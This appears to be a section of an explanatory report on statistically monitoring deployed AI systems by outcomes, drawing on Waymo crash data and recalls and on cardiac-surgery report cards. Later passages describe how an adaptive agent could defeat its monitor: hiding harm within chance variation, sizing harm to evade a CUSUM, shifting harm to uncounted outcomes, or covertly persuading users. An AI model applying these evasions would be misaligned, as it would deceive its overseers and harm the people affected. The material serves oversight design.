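If the alarm is true, the agent makes about ten extra wrong decisions a day. At the agency's estimate of £500 each, these cost £5,000 a day. The agency could require a caseworker to approve every refusal. Reviewing 200 refusals a day, at half an hour each and £25 an hour in wages, would cost £2,500 a day. The reviews are worth their cost if the alarm is more likely than not to be true, provided that nearly all the extra errors are wrongful refusals and the caseworkers catch them.

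Returning to the previous version is usually less disruptive than stopping the agent, provided that version has no serious fault of its own. The agency can keep running the suspect version on the same claims, without sending out its decisions, to continue collecting evidence. If the errors might kill people, the agency should stop the agent first and assess the disruption later. Suspending an agent may make claimants wait longer, but it doesn't risk damaging an innocent person's career, as suspending a doctor does.

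A fall in errors after the agency returns to the old version doesn't prove that the switch reduced them. After a false alarm, the error rate would return to normal whatever the agency did. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that most hospital alerts did not reappear once the regulator had contacted the trust and allowed time for improvements, but some of those alerts may also have been false alarms. Comparing the two versions in the background avoids this problem because both handle the same claims over the same days.

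The agency also has about 7,000 decisions from the seven days before the alarm, and most of them have not been audited. Until it knows the cause, it can postpone recovering any supposed overpayments based on those decisions and offer a quick second review to anyone whose claim the agent refused.

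## Where deployed AI systems are already judged by outcomes

Waymo publishes how far its driverless taxis have driven and which crashes they were in, so outsiders can compare them with human drivers. By June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five US cities. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, and estimates that people driving in the same places would have had 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 injury crashes instead of 1,020. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, the reduction is 95%.

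### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. It calculates the expected number using risk adjustment, with location as the main risk factor. It starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. It then raises the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Finally, it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

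The correction for unreported crashes is open to question because it is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer. The comparison of serious injuries doesn't use the correction.

Location matters more, as the figures for each city suggest.

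| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, but the benchmark, an estimate of how people drive in each city, varies more than threefold. Most of the difference between a 65% reduction in Los Angeles and a 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the benchmark.

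The benchmark can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are yearly averages. Crashes are more common late at night, so the comparison would be unfair to Waymo if its taxis do more night driving than other cars. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also raised the concern that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average measures the effect of putting them on today's roads, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. An operator replacing its caseworkers with an agent would likewise have to choose whether to compare the agent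 with the caseworkers' actual error rate or with the rate they would achieve when rested and attentive.

### A second count by insurers' researchers

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human figures. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead removed the driverless-car crashes that nobody would have reported if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

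Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, 22% passed this test or might have. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles driven without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%.

The reduction in crashes with a known injury was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. It would be about 72% if all seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity caused injuries. Two independent ways of handling unreported crashes therefore give similar results.

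The agreement is weaker in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. The main reason is probably that Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave extra weight to the busiest districts. Compared with their lower benchmark, Waymo's cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes, rather than 90%. Weighting by district is fairer in principle, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on one adjustment.

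In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure rests on two crashes.

Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with passengers in the car. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag fired are down by 82%, the same reduction as for injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty cars explain only part of the reduction in injury crashes.

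### A worse version inside a good average

Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, because dividing the miles into smaller groups would make each estimate less precise. The combined estimate is a reliable measure of the cars' overall effect, but a harmful new version could barely change it. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles. It would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82.1% to 81.5%.

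A separate chart for the new version wouldn't help either if it used the human benchmark. If the new version doubled the old injury crash rate, the cars would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the chart would stay near zero indefinitely. A CUSUM that used Waymo's own record as its baseline would rise by about 2.6 over those 10 million miles, more than halfway to a threshold of 4.5. Waymo evaluates each new version before release under a separate safety process, but as with the insurer's agent, such tests can miss a fault that appears only in use.

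### Closed lanes on the freeway

In 2026 Waymo's cars had a fault that their crash rate did not reveal. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of them drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. On May 18 seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on June 16, and started returning to freeways on June 25.

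In early November, three cars entered another active construction closure, near Burlingame in California. A fourth appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol operation that was holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued a recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy on November 23, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

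None of these entries could affect the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo said the closed-lane events behind the November recall led to no reported collisions or injuries, so a crash count would have missed them even if it had included freeways. Even if all 13 entries in April and May had ended in injury crashes and Waymo had counted them, the overall reduction would still have been about 81%.

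California was right not to wait for the crash rate to rise. A car driving at speed towards road workers is a sentinel event, one serious enough to investigate every time. The 13 entries happened on only three days, seven of them on a single day. Copies of the same software met the same arrangement of cones and made the same mistake, so the entries are closer to three independent events than to 13. A statistical test that treated all 13 as independent would exaggerate the evidence of a trend, but the clustering makes the fault more dangerous.

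Other specific faults led to recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

Late in 2025 Waymo updated its software to keep its cars from passing school buses stopped with red lights flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

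Waymo's cars also drove many more miles in 2026, which could account for many of the violations after the update. Even if the fix halved the chance of a violation at each stopped school bus, 60% of all violations would come after the update if the cars met three times as many stopped buses then as before. To tell how much the fix helped, the investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. The violations after the update already show that the fix was incomplete, which may be enough to require another one whatever the rate.

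### When the outcome depends on the AI's advice

A clinical AI system's output often changes the outcome used to judge it. Suppose a hospital system warns of sepsis in 100 patients, all of whom would develop it without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 40 of the cases. The records will show 60 correct warnings and 40 apparent false ones, so the system will seem to get worse if treatment improves.

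Measuring patient deaths avoids this problem, since a prevented death counts as a good result. But deaths also depend on staffing, treatment and how ill the patients were, so a rise in deaths is weak evidence about the system. A hospital would learn more from counting both deaths and the system's errors, if it had an independent way to identify the errors.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report about one patient. In systemic oversight, staff look at results over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. In their example, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance.

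The two kinds of oversight can interfere with each other. Suppose the tool misses 20 bleeds in a year, and radiologists who have seen its results catch 12 of them. If the hospital counts only the errors that radiologists correct, it will record 12. As the radiologists come to trust the tool, they might catch only 6. The recorded errors would halve, but the number of patients with an undetected bleed would rise from 8 to 14. To get a reliable count, the hospital could have a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's result.

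### Covert persuasion

An AI system could also do slow harm by changing what people believe. Suppose a chatbot covertly argues against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject comes up, and this moves opinion among them by one percentage point over eight weeks.

No single conversation could reveal a shift that small, since people change their minds for many reasons. Opinion polls would not help much either, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and even a perfect poll couldn't separate the chatbot's influence from that of eight weeks of economic news. Comparing people who use the chatbot with people who don't could also mislead, because the two groups' views may have been changing at different speeds regardless of the chatbot.

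Randomly assigning users to this chatbot or to an ordinary one would solve both problems, but small effects would still be hard to measure. If each person gave only a yes-or-no answer at the end, an experiment with 1,500 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points. Detecting a one-point shift with the same probability would require about 39,000 people in each group. Asking people both before and after, on a finer scale, considerably reduces the number of people needed.

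An experiment of the smaller size could therefore rule out a large effect, but it couldn't measure a small one precisely. A small effect could still matter, because if one user in a hundred changed sides, a chatbot with ten million users would change 100,000 minds. An operator could look for such an effect by keeping a random group of users on an earlier version and asking both groups the same questions.

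### Two proposed monitors, WATCH and CENTRY

Waymo can compare its cars with a large population of human drivers, but many operators have only their own past cases. WATCH, the monitor that Prinster and colleagues designed to tolerate harmless changes in the incoming cases, works by ranking and needs only those past cases.

Suppose the agency has measured the payment error in 999 past claims, and only 49 of those errors are larger than the error in the next claim. The new claim's error ranks 50th largest out of 1,000, so its p-value is about 0.05. A bettor who expects larger errors can place a bet on each claim that multiplies their money by 1.5 − p. If nothing has changed, a new claim is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair whatever the usual pattern of errors. Ten claims in a row with p-values of 0.05 would turn £1 into about £41.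 WATCH adjusts for case mix by weighting the past claims in this ranking.

The agency wouldn't need to estimate a baseline rate, but it would be less able to detect small rises in rare errors. If auditors recorded each claim only as right or wrong, almost all claims would tie, and the method would break the ties at random. If a 1% error rate doubled, even the best bet of this form would typically need about 30,000 audits to turn £1 into £100, while a bet designed for a doubling would need about 1,200. Ranking therefore works better when errors differ in size and many of them grow.

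Besides the simulated sepsis patients, Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on real-world datasets, and report that it outperformed earlier methods there.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that would also estimate where a risk comes from. It repeatedly predicts how an AI system and its surroundings will interact, then measures how far events depart from the prediction. It uses these differences to estimate how much risk comes from the system's data, hardware and model. The operator could then restrict whichever component seems responsible.

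CENTRY infers risk from the system's interactions instead of observing harm directly, and surprising behaviour can be harmless. It may also miss harm that grows slowly, because its predictions adapt to new interactions. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which component is responsible. They support the design with proofs, under stated assumptions, and one illustrative example, but evidence from a deployed system would be needed to show that the estimates point to the right component.

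### Laws that count events and laws that ask for rates

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a former competitor, that they judged police-reportable or possibly so. Without suitable mileage figures, they could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, and no one could tell from the 41 reports whether its cars were safer than Waymo's.

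The reports had other faults that would mislead a monitor. Companies often filed several for the same crash, so the 1,692 records covered only 977 separate incidents. In June 2025 NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, so a chart of report counts would probably have shown an improvement that month even if the cars had not changed. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and location, with and without a human driver. They also warn that reading every description by hand will become unworkable as the number of cars grows.

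General AI laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents. This suits harms that somebody can recognise as an event, such as a break-in or a loss of control. But the agency's agent makes ten extra wrong decisions a day, and none of them would be a reportable incident, even after a thousand had accumulated.

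Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to outcome monitoring. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so it would cover an agent like the agency's. But Article 72 prescribes no baseline, chart or alarm threshold, so a provider could collect and analyse years of data and still miss a doubled error rate.

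A rule that required rates would also have to specify the denominator. Miles work well for taxis because every car does roughly the same job. A general-purpose agent might correct a spelling mistake in one task and rewrite a payroll system in the next, so its rate of bad outcomes per task would change whenever customers gave it different work. Its operator would have to report each kind of task separately, with an expected risk for each, and let someone else check a random sample of the results.

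## Cardiac surgery: late detection at Bristol and the effects of published death rates

The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* covers children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary from 1984 to 1995. Between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery there than would have died in a typical English unit. The death rate in this age group was probably double that of other units. No one meant the children harm. The report describes dedicated staff in a service with too few specialist nurses, no full-time children's heart surgeon, and surgeons and cardiologists in separate hospitals.

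In *An initial synthesis of statistical sources concerning the nature and outcomes*, Spiegelhalter (1999) compared six sources, none of which was designed for estimating excess deaths or followed patients systematically. He left Bristol out of the national data and estimated how many deaths a typical centre would have had with Bristol's operations, allowing for the usual variation between centres. In hospital records from 1991 to March 1995, Bristol had 62 deaths after open-heart surgery on children of all ages, about 34 more than expected. In a voluntary register that surgeons filled in, it had 139 deaths from 1988 onwards, about 47 more than expected.

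These figures adjust only for age, type of operation and period, but Spiegelhalter thought the standard risk factors were unlikely to explain such a large gap. The inquiry also rejected case mix as an explanation.

### A death rate that failed to fall

In the mid-1980s, about 20% of children under one died after open-heart surgery at other centres, compared with 25% to 30% at Bristol. By 1995 the other centres had reduced their rate to around 12%, while Bristol's had stayed about the same. A chart with Bristol's own past as its baseline would therefore have had little to detect. The problem showed only in a comparison with other hospitals during the same years, and Bristol's doctors had the figures for one. The BRI Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* gives these death rates for children under one from documents of the time:

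| Year | Bristol | UK figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 26.5% | 21.8% (1984–86) |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (1984–87) |
| 1989/90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (1990) |

The low figure for 1990 and the figure for 1989/90 come from different documents, and the two periods may overlap. A good year like 1990 can delay an alarm. In a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) for doubled odds of death, 50 operations at the 1988 rates would add about 3.2 to the running total, and 50 at the 1990 rates would subtract about 2.9.

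Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied their risk-adjusted SPRT to Bristol and found that it could have raised an alarm after the publication of the 1991 register, which can't have appeared before 1992. If the 30 to 35 excess deaths were spread evenly, roughly 20 of them would have come after an alarm in the middle of 1992.

### Figures that nobody had to answer

Staff circulated the unit's annual reports within the hospital, but nobody had a duty to respond to them. The reports stopped after 1989/90 because the cardiologist who produced them no longer had time. A national advisory group oversaw specialist services like Bristol's. It believed the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring quality, while the College believed the group or the hospital trust was.

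James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, attributed the gap in 1989/90 to a small number of complex operations. The doctors also knew that one year's figures might mean little because the numbers were small. Both cautions were reasonable for a single year, but the doctors had also pooled results from several years, and by 1989 these were consistently poor.

A statistician who worked on the Bristol and Shipman inquiries told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), into baby deaths at another English hospital, that people tend to miss changes that accumulate slowly and give too much attention to sporadic runs of bad outcomes. Bristol's surgeons responded to such a run in September 1992, when they halted one operation on newborns, the arterial switch, after five babies had died. They made no comparable decision in response to the high death rate across many operations.

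Officials also had no fixed standard for what counted as evidence. In 1986 a professor in Cardiff wrote that Bristol's service had a reputation as the worst in the UK. Norman Halliday, the advisory group's medical secretary, said he couldn't pursue this because it came without evidence. In 1992 he received Bristol's death rates, but he told the inquiry that figures in isolation were of little value and that nobody had told him they indicated a problem. If officials had set a threshold in advance, the figures alone would have been enough to start an investigation.

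Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, tried to supply the missing evidence by analysing the records of 233 children with a colleague, Andrew Black. They didn't tell the surgeons, because Bolsin feared losing access to the data. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Annex A*, their results suggested high mortality for two operations, but the first version contained an error. One senior anaesthetist who saw data on the problem didn't show it to the surgeons because nobody had verified it. In July 1994 Bolsin gave figures to a Department of Health official who was leaving in a taxi. The official filed them without looking at them and wrote to the hospital asking for reassurance. Wisheart, who was also the hospital's medical director, advised the chief executive to reply that the problem was limited to one procedure.

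An outside review began only after Joshua Loveday, aged 18 months, died in January 1995 following an operation that a colleague of the surgeon had tried to stop. A new surgeon arrived in May, and the death rate fell below the national average. Spiegelhalter cautions that the mix of operations may have changed at the same time.

Children's heart surgery is now so much safer that deaths are a poor measure for detecting a decline in care. *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery* reports that 1.5% of children in England and Wales died within 30 days of surgery between 2015 and 2021. At that rate, a hospital would expect 12 deaths in about 800 operations, compared with 60 operations at a rate of 20%. The study therefore develops risk models for complications such as unplanned further operations or procedures, which followed 4.3% of operations.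 Hospitals still need to monitor deaths, and *Real time monitoring of risk-adjusted paediatric cardiac surgery outcomes* (Pagel, Utley and colleagues, 2018) describes three British centres that set up their own monitoring charts.

### New York's report cards

In 1989, New York State began collecting data on every coronary bypass operation, in which a surgeon uses another blood vessel to route blood around a blocked artery in the heart. The state later published death rates for hospitals and individual surgeons. Cost Management for Cardiac Care's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (1997) describes a report that covered 31 hospitals and every surgeon with more than 200 bypasses in three years. At Bristol, by contrast, parents had seen little, if any, of the data.

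*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the formula used in such reports:

adjusted rate = (observed death rate / expected death rate) × statewide death rate

The expected rate is the average of the patients' predicted risks. If the model predicts six deaths among a surgeon's 200 patients, eight die, and the statewide rate is 3%, the surgeon's adjusted rate is (8 / 6) × 3% = 4%.

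Any hospital without deaths gets an adjusted rate of zero, however few operations it does. The reports therefore also test whether the difference from the state average is statistically significant. In 2016, when the state average death rate was 1.67%, Lenox Hill Hospital had no deaths and was the only hospital significantly better than average, according to Long Island Press' *Northwell Health Cardiac Surgery Programs Among New York’s Best* (2019). By a simple Poisson calculation, a hospital with average patients would need around 220 operations without a death to be significantly better than average.

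### How much of the improvement was real?

Hannan and colleagues (1994) studied 57,187 bypass patients at all 30 hospitals that did the operation between 1989 and 1992. The share who died in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, a reduction of 21%. The adjusted rate fell further, from 4.17% to 2.45%, a reduction of 41%. Hannan and colleagues believed that collecting and publishing results had played a significant role in the decline.

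The two reductions differ because the expected death rate rose, by about 34% in three years according to the formula (0.79 / 0.59 ≈ 1.34). The adjusted figure is the fairer measure of the surgeons' improvement if patients really were that much sicker, but it exaggerates the improvement if hospitals had merely recorded more illness.

Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that recorded risk factors rose steeply. The share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease, for example, rose from about 7% in 1989 to 17% in 1991. Patients are unlikely to have changed that much in two years. Hospitals may have exaggerated, or they may have started recording real illnesses that they had left out before they knew the information would affect their scores. Either change lowers the adjusted death rate without preventing any deaths.

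Hannan and colleagues reported that predicted and actual deaths agreed at ten levels of severity. This is a good test of the model but only a weak answer to Green and Wintfeld, because a model that covers all four years can predict too few deaths at the start and too many at the end and still be right over the whole period.

Evidence from outside the state's database is more persuasive. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* describes a study of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, in which mortality after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally. Changes in how surgeons filled in the state's forms couldn't have produced that difference.

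It is harder to establish whether publication caused the improvement. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* found that mortality fell by a comparable amount between 1990 and 1994 in Massachusetts, which then had no statewide reporting of outcomes. A later Medicare study by Hannan, *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, found lower adjusted mortality in regions that published results or ran formal improvement programmes. New Jersey was the only region with a significant reduction between 1994 and 1999, and the only one to start a programme in those years. The timing suggests that the programme helped, but this is a single case. According to the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, mortality in Cleveland declined no faster than in the rest of Ohio after a similar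 programme covering several conditions began there.

Part of New York's improvement may have come from changes in who operated. Hannan, Kumar and colleagues, in *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality*, studied the role of surgeons' caseloads. Some surgeons who performed few operations and had high death rates stopped operating in the state. Their departure would lower the overall death rate even if no remaining surgeon got better, and patients would still benefit.

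### Patients whom surgeons turned away

Critics also argued that surgeons could protect their scores by refusing the sickest patients. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) studied the records of the Cleveland Clinic, a large referral hospital in Ohio, and reported that many patients had come from New York. This is weak evidence by itself, because patients travel to famous hospitals for many reasons. The clinic's records also can't show how many equally sick people had surgery in New York.

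Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania, another state that published results. About six in ten cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients, and a similar share of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on them. Surgeons had little reason to claim this falsely, though the survey didn't count how many patients they had refused.

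The Medicare study that found a 33% fall in New York also found no evidence that high-risk patients had to leave the state for surgery or that their access to it had declined. This is good evidence that elderly patients did not leave in large numbers, but a small number of refusals among the very sickest would be harder to detect.

Dranove and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. This avoided part of the problem, because a surgeon can't remove a patient's death from the figures by refusing to operate. They used Medicare and hospital data from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. The systematic review reports that average mortality rose by 0.45 percentage points, though the statistical evidence was marginal. Dranove and colleagues concluded that report cards had led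 hospitals to select patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result.

The two Medicare studies can both be right about mortality, because deaths after bypass surgery can fall while deaths among all heart patients rise if surgeons operate on healthier people. But the studies conflict over whether sick patients lost access to surgery. The evidence shows that surgeons had an incentive to avoid risky patients and that some responded to it, but not how many patients they refused.

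### An automatic test in Massachusetts

Massachusetts introduced its own public reports in 2002. When the state first identified a hospital with unusually high mortality, the public learned of it only 2 to 2.75 years after the operations. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues tested whether an automated risk-adjusted SPRT could have found the same hospitals sooner. They used the records of 23,020 bypass operations at up to 14 hospitals between January 2002 and September 2007.

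The researchers set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death, with an α of 5% and a β of 10%. Each month, they estimated patients' risks with a model fitted to the previous 11 months. They reset the running total to zero every year so they could compare the results with the state's annual reports.

| | Flagged by the state | Not flagged by the state |
|---|---|---|
| SPRT alarm | 5 hospital-years | 1 |
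| No SPRT alarm | 0 | 77 |

The SPRT therefore found every case in the official reports and raised one false alarm, for a hospital in 2002, the first year. The early risk models were based on little data and poorly calibrated, which may have contributed to the false alarm. (The paper gives 80 as the number of hospital-years that the state didn't flag, but its total of 83 leaves only 78.)

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Four of the five official cases were the same hospital in successive years. The state and the SPRT also used the same patients and risk factors, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm poor care. Matheny and colleagues used records that the state had already checked by hand, while a live system would work with rougher data. Hospitals also submitted their data only every three months.

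The yearly reset also made the test less sensitive. To raise an alarm, a hospital's total had to reach the upper boundary of log(0.90 / 0.05), or 2.9. In 2002, a hospital of average size with doubled odds of death would have added about 2.8 to its total over a year. By 2007, such a hospital would have added only 1.3, because there were fewer operations and fewer deaths. The absence of alarms in the last two years is therefore weak evidence that every hospital was performing well.

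The state's main analysis compared each hospital with a statewide average that included that hospital, and it identified none of the five outliers. The state detected them only by predicting each hospital's deaths from the other hospitals' data.

The records also show a change in who had surgery. Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood to keep their organs working, made up 2.2% of bypass patients in 2002 and 0.8% in 2007. Their number fell from about 100 to about 27, while the total number of bypasses fell by only a quarter. Surgeons may have been avoiding these patients, or more of them may have received other treatment. The recorded rate of kidney failure barely changed (7.3% and 7.5%), so these figures show no general rise in recorded illness like the one in New York.

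### Three ways to improve a score

A surgeon can lower an adjusted death rate by operating better, by changing the recorded risk or by choosing different patients. The surgeon with eight deaths where the model predicted six could get the same improvement in each way:

| Change | Deaths | Expected deaths | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 4% |
| Operates better and saves two patients | 6 | 6 | 3% |
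| Records more illness in the same patients | 8 | 8 | 3% |
| Turns away ten frail patients | 5 | 5 | 3% |

In the last row, the model gives each of the ten patients a 10% risk of death, but the surgeon can see that they are frailer than the form shows and that their risk is closer to 30%. Refusing them lowers the predicted number of deaths by one and the actual number by about three. If the model had been right about these patients, refusing them would not, on average, have improved the surgeon's results relative to the prediction. Refusing patients helps the surgeon's results when the surgeon has information that the model leaves out, although a surgeon who simply distrusts the model may also refuse risky patients. An AI agent under a similar monitor could have the same three options.

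A more accurate risk model reduces the incentive to turn patients away, but it can increase the incentive to exaggerate their risk, because each additional risk factor is another entry that a hospital can inflate. The two problems therefore need separate remedies.

### Audited records and fixed assignment

To detect exaggerated risk, someone independent has to check the recorded illnesses against the medical notes. Suppose auditors reread a random 50 of the surgeon's 200 files. The expected number of deaths among these patients is two based on the surgeon's forms, but 1.5 based on the auditors' findings. Reducing the expected number for all 200 patients by the same proportion lowers it from eight to six, and the adjusted rate returns to 4%. With only 50 files the correction would be imprecise, so a large discrepancy should lead to a fuller audit.

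The sample has to include patients who survived. Almost all of the surgeon's patients survive, so most of the expected deaths are calculated from survivors' forms, and an audit of deaths alone would miss most of the exaggeration. Massachusetts reviews every case with a bad outcome and a sample of the rest. *Survival enhancing indications for coronary artery bypass graft surgery in California* describes how California's bypass programme audits hospitals on site every year. The programme also checks state death records for patients who died elsewhere within 30 days. Without that check, a hospital could improve its figures by discharging dying patients early. This was possible under New York's early system, which counted only deaths in hospital. By 2014 the state was also counting deaths within 30 days of surgery, as *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons’ Number of Years in Practice and Surgical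 Outcomes* explains.

An audit can only check whether the form matches the notes, which the surgeon may also have written. Laboratory results and the referring doctor's records are harder for the surgeon to influence. Auditors also can't object to a hospital that orders more tests and finds more real illness, but the comparison will still favour that hospital if the others don't do the same.

Auditing the forms of patients who had surgery can't detect surgeons avoiding patients, because those they turned away have no forms. To remedy this, a referral office could assign patients by rota or at random before surgeons can choose, and count each outcome under whoever received the case first, as with the agency's claims. The ten frail patients would then stay on the first surgeon's record.

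Surgeons must still be free to refuse, because an operation can kill someone who would have lived for years on medication. The record should therefore include everyone referred for surgery, whether or not they have the operation, with an expected risk for each person. Each refusal then counts for or against the surgeon, depending on whether it helped or harmed the patient. Follow-up has to last much longer than 30 days, because surgery is most dangerous at the start, while a patient who needed the operation and didn't get it may die months later.

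## What an agent that responds to the monitor can defeat

Some surgeons responded to published death rates by avoiding risky patients, and hospitals began to record more illness. An AI agent can also respond to its monitor. It is adaptive if its behaviour depends on what it knows or infers about the monitor, even if it has no plan or ill intent. If an operator keeps retraining an agent until its chart stops raising alarms, the agent may end up making fewer errors, or making errors that the auditors tend to miss.

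Shewhart and Page designed their charts for factory processes, which don't react to being measured. The charts' calculations depend on five assumptions that an adaptive agent can violate.

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails | What helps to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The record is trustworthy | Bad outcomes never reach the count | Records and verdicts that the agent can't influence |
| The unit of monitoring is stable | Each new unit starts with a clean chart | A count that continues across versions and copies |
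| The operator knows the baseline rate | Hidden harm grows in proportion to volume | Random assignment to a comparator |
| Observation continues | Harm starts after the last check | Random audits for as long as the agent is in use |
| The outcome captures the harm | Harm moves to something nobody counts | Several outcomes, and follow-up of every case received |

### How much harm chance can hide

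Chance hides some harm even when all five assumptions hold. Suppose the baseline rate p is exactly 1%, and someone reliable gives a verdict on every case. If the cases are independent, the number of bad outcomes in n cases has an average of np and a standard deviation of

√(np(1 − p))

In 10,000 cases, a normal agent produces 100 bad outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. In a million cases, the average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100. A normal agent exceeds its average by more than one standard deviation about one time in six, so an excess of that size is only weak evidence of harm. The number of extra bad outcomes that chance can hide therefore grows with the square root of the number of cases. With a hundred times as many cases, chance can hide only ten times as many extra bad outcomes, and their share of all cases falls from one in 1,000 to one in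 10,000.

One standard deviation is a convenient scale, not a limit on how much harm the agent can hide. An alarm set at three standard deviations would leave room for about 300 extra bad outcomes in a million.

Checking only a sample of decisions lets an agent cause more harm undetected. The agency's agent decides about 250,000 claims a year. If auditors read them all, the standard deviation in the number of wrong decisions would be about 50. They read a tenth, so they expect to find 250 errors, with a standard deviation of about 16. They multiply the errors they find by ten to estimate the total for all claims, so the standard deviation of that estimate is about 160, more than three times as large.

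The same limit applies to a chart that runs indefinitely. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied a CUSUM whose adversary knows the average time between false alarms and chooses the size of the harm accordingly. They defined damage as the rate of harm multiplied by the average delay before the alarm, and found that the greatest possible damage grows with the square root of the average time between false alarms. Their model is a continuous random process, not a count of errors, but the agency's figures fit it well. The agency's chart gives a false alarm about every 28,000 audited cases, and one standard deviation over that many cases is about 17 errors. At the same threshold, the slight rise in the error rate that did the most damage added about 16 errors before the alarm.

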